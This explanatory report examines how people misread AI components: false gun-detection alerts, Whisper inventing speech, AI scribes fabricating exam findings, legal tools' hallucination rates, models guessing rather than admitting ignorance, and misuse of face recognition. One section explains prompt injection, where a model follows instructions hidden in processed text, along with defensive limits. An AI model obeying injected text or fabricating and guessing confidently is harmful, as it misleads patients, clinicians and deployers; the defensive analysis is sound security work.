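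The students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, say that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four led to such a call. Matthews points out that the others were not all errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The alleged 90% score might also have been unusually high. But if most alerts that reached the schools had scores near 90%, the scores could not have been calibrated as the probability of a real gun.

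### Human review and tuned thresholds

Omnilert says its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The record partly supports this. The monitoring stage removed most of the false flags, and the district's reviewers saw within two minutes that there was no gun. But Omnilert's reviewers had let the alert through, and 15 people received it, ten of them in the police department. Human review failed at Kenwood because the original alert kept circulating after the district's reviewers had rejected it. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Investigators could not verify that administrators had received the training the district described, because the district produced no attendance records.

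Companies that scan for illegal images also rely on human review, but their published error rates cover only the software and don't show how often the reviewers are wrong. The San Francisco father's photographs would have been hard to judge even for a careful reviewer who didn't know about the nurse's request. EDRi, a group that campaigns against scanning private messages, objects in its *Briefing on the fundamental differences between spam malware filters and CSA detection* (2025) that a proposed EU law would have a central office forward reports to the police unless they were "manifestly unfounded". Under that standard, a reviewer who thinks an image is probably legal would still have to send it on.

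Vendors also reply that customers can tune the threshold. As with face searches, a stricter setting means fewer false alarms but more misses, and the best choice depends on what happens after a flag. A low threshold may be sensible if a trained reviewer will look at every image and nothing else follows from a flag, but it is dangerous if a flag closes an account or sends armed police. Deployers who lower the threshold because people will check the results should expect those people to see mostly false alarms, which may make them less careful.

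Gun detectors make both kinds of error. *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a school that switched off a different company's system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. However, *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's system identified six real firearms. In a lawsuit against Omnilert, a student wounded in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the company's software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. With a lower threshold, the software might have detected the pistol if a camera had a clear enough view, but it would also have sent schools more alerts like the one at Kenwood.

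## What happens when a generative model is used as a transcriber, a search engine or a rule-follower?

A generative model can produce text that looks like a transcript, a search result or the output of a program with fixed rules. People who build one into a product may then expect it to write down only what someone said, to look up its facts, or to keep the developer's instructions apart from the text it processes. A demonstration often fails to correct these expectations, because the product usually behaves as if they were true. But the model writes by choosing one likely token after another. Most of the evidence is about the resulting failures, and only a little is about what the builders believed.

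### Text from audio without speech

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses an encoder to turn audio into numbers and a decoder to write the transcript one token at a time, based on those numbers and the words it has already written. When someone speaks clearly, the audio makes one word far more likely than the rest. Silence or background noise makes no particular word much more likely, but the probabilities still sum to 1, so the decoder will write something unless stopping is the most likely choice. Its first few words then make a fluent continuation more likely. Whisper's developers built in some checks against such failures, but *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes how the model still produces sentences for recordings that contain no speech.

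The best-known evidence dates from 2024. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke). About 1% of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were obviously harmful, such as those describing violence or implying a false authority. The rate of invented text was higher in recordings with long pauses, so people who struggle to find words were more likely to be affected.

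The usual test of speech software can easily miss this. Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with a correct one:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. If a clinic tests the software on recordings with 50,000 words of speech, one invented ten-word sentence about a drug raises the error rate by 0.02 percentage points. When a recording has no speech, $N$ is 0 and the error rate is undefined. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts how often Whisper outputs any text for recordings whose correct transcript is empty.

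Such counts vary widely. The same paper cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same model on another collection. The length of a recording affects the rate, so an integrator can't use either figure to predict the rate in a waiting room or a call centre.

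*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can usually recognise and remove text that the model invents when transcribing recordings of speech. But they need to compare the transcript with the audio, and someone who thinks the software only writes down what people say has little reason to do that.

### Clinical notes and extracted data

After recording and transcribing a consultation, an AI medical scribe also drafts the clinical note. *For the record*, a review of this technology, distinguishes the transcript, which has to be faithful to what people said, from the note, which requires judgement about what is clinically relevant and what the writer can safely leave out. A doctor who thinks of the note as a tidied transcript might check it for misheard words but not for a treatment that nobody mentioned.

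*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes both kinds of error in a clinic that writes its notes in Dutch. The scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported having no fun. Both errors sound a little like the drug names they replaced. The scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment, which can't be a mishearing of one word. The clinic still valued the scribe because it cut documentation time by about 30% per visit.

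For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. They used recorded British and American consultations and 40 scenarios they had written, and collected 565 notes. An AI model flagged possible errors, and a panel of models tried to refute each one that seemed important. The panel confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked samples and agreed with 32 of 33 confirmed findings.

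Some of the errors involved telephone calls, where a physical examination is impossible. Two of the three products still recorded patients' own accounts as physical examinations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Most clinical notes have such a section, so a generative model is likely to produce one, though the audit did not test that explanation. The next doctor to read the note would assume a colleague had seen the rash.

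The one-in-three figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The products also had no access to a patient record, which many clinics would supply. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%.

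The unit of counting matters too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found unsupported content in 1.47% of them. They judged 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If a note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, the chance that it contains at least one unsupported sentence is

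$$1-(1-0.0147)^{20}\approx 0.26 .$$

A vendor could therefore advertise its notes as 98.5% free of invented statements even though about one patient in four gets a note that contains one.

Missing facts are harder to catch than invented ones. A doctor can see a wrong sentence and delete it, but has to remember what the patient said to notice an omission, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that physicians reported in a 2024 pilot after checking 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Automated checking doesn't yet solve the problem, since language models performed close to chance at spotting omissions in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The proposed explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the model to check.

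Extracting facts from a source can look even more like copying than writing a note does. In a test of an AI scribe with a camera, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* compared 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories with a human record. The scribe got 46 (about 2%) wrong, of which 10 were missing and 36 contained incorrect information. It recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergies, and replaced one drug in a combination pill with another. Nothing in an "allergies" field shows that its content is wrong, and software that reads the field later will treat it like any other entry.

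Longer documents give the model more chances to make a mistake. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, reports results from a test in which models answer questions about professional PDFs with tables, footnotes and exclusions. The best model in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks. This score may understate how well the model does, because the test gives no credit for a nearly complete answer. Each document has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one 92% of the time would meet all 13 about 34% of the time. For an insurer that needs every exclusion in a policy, though, the 33.2% figure is the more relevant one.

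None of these tests asked doctors or buyers what they thought the software did. The closest evidence on buyers comes from Ontario, where the provincial government had approved 20 scribe vendors for healthcare providers. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised how officials had evaluated them. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 products had made at least one error in tests with two simulated consultations. Nine had fabricated information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). Officials may have approved these products because they thought of a scribe as a recording device, or they may have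 known the risk and expected doctors to correct the notes.

### Legal research tools that search before they write

Chat logs from O'Brien and colleagues showed that many users assumed a chat assistant could look things up when it had no web access. Adding a retrieval step makes that belief partly true, because a search finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. But the model still composes each sentence, and what it learned in training still influences the wording.

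Sellers of legal research tools presented this design as a cure for hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes Casetext's claim of "eliminating" invented content and LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" legal citations. In the paper's preregistered test, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often, so the search helped, but a lawyer who relied on the advertising would have expected a rate near zero.

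LexisNexis's promise also covered less than a hurried reader might think. A citation can link to a real case even when the sentence before it misstates what the court decided. A lawyer who only confirms that the linked case exists has checked the search step but not the generated sentence.

These percentages describe products from 2024 and are out of date for what the same companies sell now. Testers still consider hallucination a problem. For example, Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work passes every other criterion.

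### How often models guess

When a model has no search tool, or its search finds nothing useful, it can either admit that it doesn't know or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions on subjects including law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$h=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}} ,$$

the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

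The formula leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The scores and rates together give approximate results for three of the models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
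|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Of the three models, Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers and the most wrong ones. An integrator who compares them by counting right answers will choose it. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does between about 0.6 and four times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Argon is better above that range. The developers of a quiz app and a drug information line could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same table.

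Counting only right answers also rewards guessing. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing earns $p$ on average and declining earns nothing, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1 ,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.5. A developer who trains or selects models on tests of the simpler kind may end up with one that rarely admits ignorance.

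Developers also publish test results for their own models, and these can change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had boosted some of GPT-6 Astra's figures and kept changing others after the launch, so a buyer comparing such figures should note when each was published. The Artificial Analysis test measures recall, so its rates don't apply directly to a product that searches before answering.

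### Confidence figures that the model writes

Developers often ask a model to state its confidence, then let the software act only on answers above some threshold. But a statement such as "95% confident" is generated text like the rest of the answer, and the figure isn't calculated from how often the model was right about similar questions.

The figure can still be informative, because training can teach a model to write high numbers where it tends to be right and low numbers where it tends to be wrong. Such numbers could be as well calibrated as a classifier's score, but whether a particular model's numbers are calibrated has to be measured. A limited search found no recent test of this for the current leading models.

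The guessing rates are the closest evidence, though indirect, of whether the model's stated confidence is useful. When GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. This suggests that it either often can't tell when it is about to be wrong or can tell but answers anyway. But a model could guess freely and still report low confidence in each guess, so a high guessing rate doesn't prove that its stated confidence is useless.

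An integrator can check this with their own data. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 400 past questions whose correct answers the staff know, and writes "95%" beside 200 of them. If 160 of those 200 are right, the true rate is about 80%, give or take five or six points, so if the shop accepts every answer marked 95%, about one in five will be wrong. The other 200 answers matter too, because the percentages are only useful for choosing which answers to check if they are higher for answers that are more likely to be right. A model that writes "80%" beside every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help the shop choose. A new version of the model needs a new test, because the relation between its percentages and its accuracy may have changed.

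### Instructions and data in the same prompt

Prompt injection happens when software adds text to a prompt and the model follows something in that text as an instruction. The prompt seems to prevent this by keeping commands apart from data, as programmers have spent decades learning to do. The developer writes the instructions, the software adds a customer's message underneath, and the model appears to apply the instructions to the message.

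David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the agency's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, which they already know. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a program sends the database text as part of a command when it should have treated that text as data, and the attacker may be able to read or change everything stored there.

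Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the orders of customer ___", and sends the customer's name separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats whatever the customer types only as a name to look up.

A prompt does not separate instructions from data as a database query can. The model receives the developer's instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can put tags around the message or train the model to prioritize their instructions. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the tags are themselves tokens, and the learned priority is only a tendency, which the model may not always follow. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases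 have.

The comparison has some value. Both problems come from treating data as instructions, and a developer who has never thought about untrusted text benefits from hearing it. It does harm when the developer also assumes that a fix exists. A team might install a filter that blocks suspicious phrases, consider the problem solved, and then give the model access to customers' accounts. David C warns against relying on such filters because the same request can take endless forms.

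The evidence that practitioners hold this belief comes from one expert, who observed it in colleagues but gave no count. The observation resembles Bieringer and colleagues' interviews, in which engineers asked about attacks on models often described ordinary break-ins. In both cases, people with expertise applied it to a system that works differently from the ones they knew.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges for them. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text, and limit the harm when it does.

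The most important limit is ordinary code that controls which actions the system may take. Suppose the shop's assistant reads messages and can issue refunds. The surrounding program can check that the sender placed the order, refuse any refund above the price paid, and pass large refunds to a member of staff. These checks work the same way whatever the model writes. A prompt can also tell the model never to refund more than the price paid, but that instruction is only part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it.

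A second rule, which David C credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A customer can look up only their own orders, so an assistant reading that customer's message should have the same limit. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers could not also search the company's private files, even though the buyer may have wanted it to do both.

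David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since a series of failed calls may show that someone is testing the system. Some uses will remain too risky, and for those he says to consider not using a language model.

### Which error rates have fallen

Supporters of newer models can object that much of this evidence is old and that practitioners' beliefs about the models are now nearly true. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, made a similar objection to the Ontario audit. He said it was not news that AI scribes from 2024 had hallucinated, and that serious deployments assume a clinician will review the notes, but he conceded that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026).

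The products Fox and colleagues tested were current in summer 2026 and still made errors in a substantial share of notes. Nobody had applied the same standard to AI scribes from 2024, so the audit can't show whether the rate has fallen. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. If that comparison is fair, replacing a doctor's note with an unreviewed AI draft would add errors, but fewer than the 31% figure alone would suggest.

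In speech recognition, researchers have reduced the amount of text that models write over noise. Aparin and colleagues altered Whisper large-v3's internal signals while it ran and cut the rate at which it did this from 86.88% to 27.33% on the same recordings. Calm-Whisper achieved a reduction of over 80% by another method. But a newer design doesn't guarantee a low rate. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognising whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested four other recent systems on noise, and they wrote text for 25% to 36% of the files. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%.

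An improvement in a research paper reaches patients and callers only if someone installs it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes Whisper as the model in use, regardless of current rankings. Developers have also trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass on its errors, though Calm-Whisper reports that one such model, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

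Guessing rates are hard to compare over long periods because Artificial Analysis revised its test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, the guessing rate rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate rose from 4% with Argon to 11% with Carbon, although Carbon also answered more questions correctly (58%, compared with 48% for Argon). An integrator who upgrades to a model that answers more questions correctly may therefore get one that guesses more often on the questions it can't answer correctly.

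Models have probably also become harder to attack through their prompts. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, still records successful attacks on leading models, but the company says no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon.

When errors are accidental, reducing their rate makes a system safer. A scribe that invents something in one note in 1,000 is far safer than one that does so in one note in four. A low failure rate protects less against attackers, because they can choose their inputs and try again. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The shop's refund limit would hold even when an attack on the model succeeds, because the program enforces the limit independently of the model.

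## How much of the harm comes from mistaken beliefs, and how much from other causes?

An organisation can misuse an AI component even if nobody there misunderstands it. To blame a misdeployment on a mistaken belief, an investigator has to show that the practitioner held the belief at the time, that it shaped the decision, and that a correct belief would have led to a different one. Most failure records contain little evidence on any of these points. The Killinger case is unusual because a camera recorded the officer explaining his reasoning during the arrest.

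### Testing whether a belief caused the harm

What someone would have done with a correct belief is the hardest part to establish. Suppose 100 online shops let software cancel an order whenever a message scores above 0.9 against a stored cancellation request. In a survey, 60 of the integrators who built these systems say that a high cosine means two messages ask for the same thing. It is tempting to conclude that better information would have prevented 60 of the 100 designs. But half of those 60 might have kept the design anyway, because a better check costs more and their managers wanted the feature that month. If $q$ is the share of integrators who hold the mistaken belief, and $c$ is the share of those who would decide differently without it, then a correct belief would prevent

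$$q\times c=0.6\times0.5=0.3$$

of the misdeployments, or 30 out of 100.

Researchers can estimate $q$ from interviews and tests. To estimate $c$, they need an experiment in which they correct the belief of some randomly chosen integrators and compare what those integrators build with what the others build. None of the practitioner studies described so far did this for the confusion between matchers, classifiers and generative models, so nobody can yet estimate the share of harm that comes from it.

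A failure can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a security guard trusts every face recognition alert, and a manager has ordered staff to act on every alert. Correcting the guard's belief would not prevent the failure unless the manager also withdrew the order.

### Products that do not work

Some AI components fail at their task no matter what their users believe about them. In 2022, Raji and colleagues argued that scholars, the press and policymakers often debate whether an AI system is ethical without first asking whether it works. They used case studies to build a taxonomy of failures, which includes impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints the taxonomy and applies it to general-purpose AI.

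The buyer of a useless product usually also believes, mistakenly, that it works. But general knowledge of how that type of component works won't correct this belief. A college that understood base rates perfectly could still buy a detector like Workado's, because it would have to test the detector on writing like its students' to find out how inaccurate it was. Even testing may not settle the question for general-purpose models, because it is hard to design evaluations that represent how people will use them, as the interim report explains.

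A product can also improve while its users' beliefs stay the same. The interim report warned that some language models had trouble with negation and could confuse advice to do something with advice not to do it, though it cited research suggesting that more capable models overcome this. A developer who assumed that any language model would handle negation correctly may have been wrong about an early model and nearly right about its successor, without learning anything. A drop in failures therefore doesn't show that practitioners' understanding has improved.

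### Commercial pressure

Commercial pressure can lead to unsafe deployments with or without creating false beliefs. A vendor that exaggerates what its product can do misleads its customers, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* suggests that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk. But when a company launches a product despite its own doubts, to meet a deadline or keep up with a competitor, there is no false belief to correct.

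These cases can look identical from the outside, since both companies launch something they have barely tested. Internal emails or test results could distinguish the cases, but outsiders seldom see such records unless a lawsuit or an investigation makes them public.

### Knowledge lost between teams

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. Most of the organisations were outside big tech, and 28 of the participants had at least five years' experience. Teams found collaboration especially difficult when working out requirements, negotiating the quality and quantity of training data, and fitting the model into the product.

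Information can get lost when one team hands work to another. In one organisation, a product team gave a separate model team its requirements and training data, and got back a model that its own software could call. Software engineers often divide work this way, putting each component behind an interface so that other teams can use it without knowing how it works. This is safe as long as the interface's description contains everything the other teams need to know. According to earlier research that Nahar and colleagues cite, it rarely does, and developers often have to look elsewhere for the missing information.

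The online shop could lose track of both a requirement and a limitation in this way. Suppose its manager wants software that acts on cancellation requests, but the data scientists are asked to score how similar two messages are. They build a good matcher and notice that adding "not" to a message barely lowers the score. They don't mention this because it would do little harm in a search tool. The software engineer receives a function that returns a number and sets the threshold at 0.9. The data scientists understand cosine similarity well, and the engineer may never have thought about what the number means. Strictly speaking, nobody held a false belief, but telling the engineer how little "not" changes the score could still have prevented the failure.

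Differences in training make such gaps more likely. Data scientists often learn to train models on a fixed dataset, without deploying the result or building a system around it. Software engineers learn to build and deploy systems on a limited budget, but research cited by Nahar and colleagues found that those who took up data science without further education were often naive about building models. The interviews showed that smaller organisations and those new to machine learning struggled more.

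The participants described difficulties in working together, not accidents, so the study makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show how often lost information leads to harm. It may also give a skewed picture of who loses the information, because 23 participants worked mainly on machine learning and only nine mainly on software engineering. In several organisations, the researchers could interview only one person. They spoke to few managers and no clients, the people who often set the requirements. The ten participants who commented on a draft of the findings all broadly agreed with it.

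### The Osorio ruling

A police department can have the right rule about face matches and still make a wrongful arrest. According to ID Tech, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, department policy already treated a face match as only an investigative lead.

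In early November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also held that Kilmer does not have qualified immunity at this stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Judges generally assume that the facts in the complaint are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case this early, so the ruling doesn't establish what Kilmer did or believed.

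Kilmer may not have known the policy, he may have thought this match was strong enough to be an exception, or he may have ignored the policy. A better understanding of face searches might have helped in the first two cases, but probably not in the last. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) also tells officers, in a policy template, that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. But that template was revised in May 2025, after the arrest, so the template isn't evidence of what Florence officers had read in 2024.

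Whoever approved the warrant may have held the mistaken belief that mattered most. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. If that is right, the person who approved it thought the evidence was stronger than it was. Teaching that person about face recognition would help only if warrant applications disclosed when police had used it.

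In a more detailed allegation of this kind, from a Florida lawsuit, ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses an officer named O'Connell of deliberately omitting evidence from his sworn application for a warrant against a man named Dillon. The probe image was low quality, and Dillon's distinctive features differed from the suspect's. The suspect was supposedly a regular at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, but Dillon lived several hours' drive away in Fort Myers. A search of number plate records also indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county around the day of the incident.

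If the allegations are true, O'Connell had the kind of independent evidence that can expose a false match. Leaving it out might have been dishonest, as the ACLU argues, but an officer overconfident in the software's match might also leave out the plate records, reasoning that a suspect can borrow a car.

According to the ACLU of Ohio, Cleveland police in the Tolbert case also did not tell a judge about a facial recognition search, the trial judge suppressed the evidence they found with the warrant, and prosecutors appealed.

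### The Rite Aid case

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for people on a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers. The software alerted employees to matches by email or phone. The FTC alleged that employees then followed customers around the store, ordered them to leave or called the police, and that many of the alerts were false. CBS News reports that one employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

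A December 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. According to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023), the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot that had run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier.

The best evidence of misunderstanding comes from the stores. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's training did not adequately warn employees that the software could produce false matches. An employee who had never heard of false matches might reasonably assume that an alert meant a known shoplifter had come in. However, the company also told employees to act on alerts, so some may have confronted customers even though they doubted the match.

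It is less clear what the managers believed. According to the FTC, the vendor had expressly disclaimed responsibility for accuracy, and Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the software. The FTC concluded that the company had no "reasonable basis to believe" that any given alert was likely to be accurate, but the managers could have trusted the software without one. The FTC also says the company kept using the alerts after the problem of false matches became apparent. If the managers knew about the problem by then, ignorance doesn't explain why they continued.

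| Allegation | Type of failure | Could a correct belief have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not adequately warn employees about false matches | Training, which probably left some employees with a false belief | Yes, if employees were free to question an alert |
| Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it | Testing | Possibly, since a buyer who expects false matches has a reason to test |
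| Rite Aid did not enforce standards for image quality | Oversight | Possibly, if managers did not know how much poor pictures increase false matches |
| Rite Aid did not track false matches | Monitoring | Possibly at first, but not once managers knew about the problem |
| Rite Aid did not make employees follow its rule on reporting a "bad match" | Monitoring | Probably not, since the rule shows that the company already expected bad matches |

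A Rite Aid manager who didn't know how the software worked could still have spotted some of its errors by counting alerts per person. In one five-day period, the software generated more than 900 alerts for a single person in more than 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. Even if that person had visited Rite Aid ten times that week, about 99% of those alerts would have been false.

Stores could also have checked individual alerts by asking customers for identification before telling them to leave, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes in its summary of the complaint. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training for employees who operated the system, but the FTC found the training and supervision inadequate.

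### Where a correct belief would help

Correcting a belief is most likely to prevent harm when the person who holds it also makes the decision and has a safer option they can realistically choose. For example, an integrator who learns that a matcher can miss the word "not" can ask customers to confirm before the software cancels an order. A teacher who learns to take the base rate into account can look for other evidence before accusing a flagged student. These are predictions based on how the components work, since no study observed such people before and after their beliefs were corrected.

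When a decision depends on someone else's account, the correct information has to reach the person who decides. The engineer needs the data scientists to report the matcher's weakness, and a judge needs the police to disclose the face search and any evidence against the match. Teaching a detective how face searches work won't help the judge if the detective leaves the search out of the application.

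Better understanding by users would not have fixed the software bug that altered digits at Xerox's default settings. It also would not have made the principal at Kenwood High School notice that reviewers had cancelled the gun alert. Even if Rite Aid's employees had understood similarity scores, managers would still have needed to enforce the rule on reporting bad matches.

Some safeguards work even when nobody knows why a person made a mistake. If courts refused to issue arrest warrants based on a face match alone, they would stop both an officer who trusts the software too much and one who knows better but is in a hurry, as long as the warrant application disclosed the match. ID Tech reports that a committee of New Jersey lawmakers has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

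## Do explanation tools correct practitioners' beliefs?

Someone who builds a classifier into a product usually can't see why it gave a particular score, so they may guess wrongly. Explanation tools are meant to replace the guess with a chart of what influenced the score. Researchers have tested two kinds on practitioners. SHAP calculates importance scores for models too complicated to read directly, while generalised additive models (GAMs) are simple enough to plot piece by piece. The tests all used models that make predictions from tables of data, and none included a similarity matcher, so they bear only indirectly on the confusion between matchers, classifiers and generative models.

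### How to read the charts

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, takes the gap between a model's score for one case and its average score, and divides that gap among the case's features. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the shop's fraud classifier gives an average score of 0.10 across all orders, 0.30 for large orders and 0.20 for orders to a new address, and gives 0.60 to an order with both features. The large size adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.40 if it is added after the new address, so SHAP assigns it the average of the two, 0.30. The new address adds 0.10 if it is added first and 0.30 if it is added second, so it gets 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, which is the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.60.

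With *d* features, SHAP averages over every order in which it could add them:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the value for feature $i$, $S$ runs over all sets of the other features, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula doesn't specify how to average over the features outside $S$. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of averaging, which can rank the features of the same case differently.

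A GAM needs no such calculation, because it gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

$$z=b+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Anyone can plot each function as a curve. Suppose a GAM predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, and its curve for age is 0.2 at 37, 1.4 at 38 and 0.25 at 39. If a person's other features add up to −1.0, the totals are −0.8, 0.4 and −0.75, which give probabilities of 31%, 60% and 32%. The model would predict a high income for this person at 38 but not at 37 or 39. The chart shows correctly what the model does, but nothing about being 38 explains the spike, so a careful reader would check the data.

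### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, deliberately created a spike like this. In income data from the 1994 US census, they changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned over $50,000. Analysts often fill gaps in data with an average. Because only high earners received the false age, the model learned to treat 38 as a sign of a high income.

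The researchers chose this fault and five other problems after interviewing six data scientists about their daily work. They then watched 11 people at a large technology company explore the data and a model with either SHAP or a GAM. Each participant had a printed tutorial on the tool and answered a question related to each problem. The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, as finding the problem. Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, largely repeated the study with ten participants at the bank ING, using data about credit applicants.

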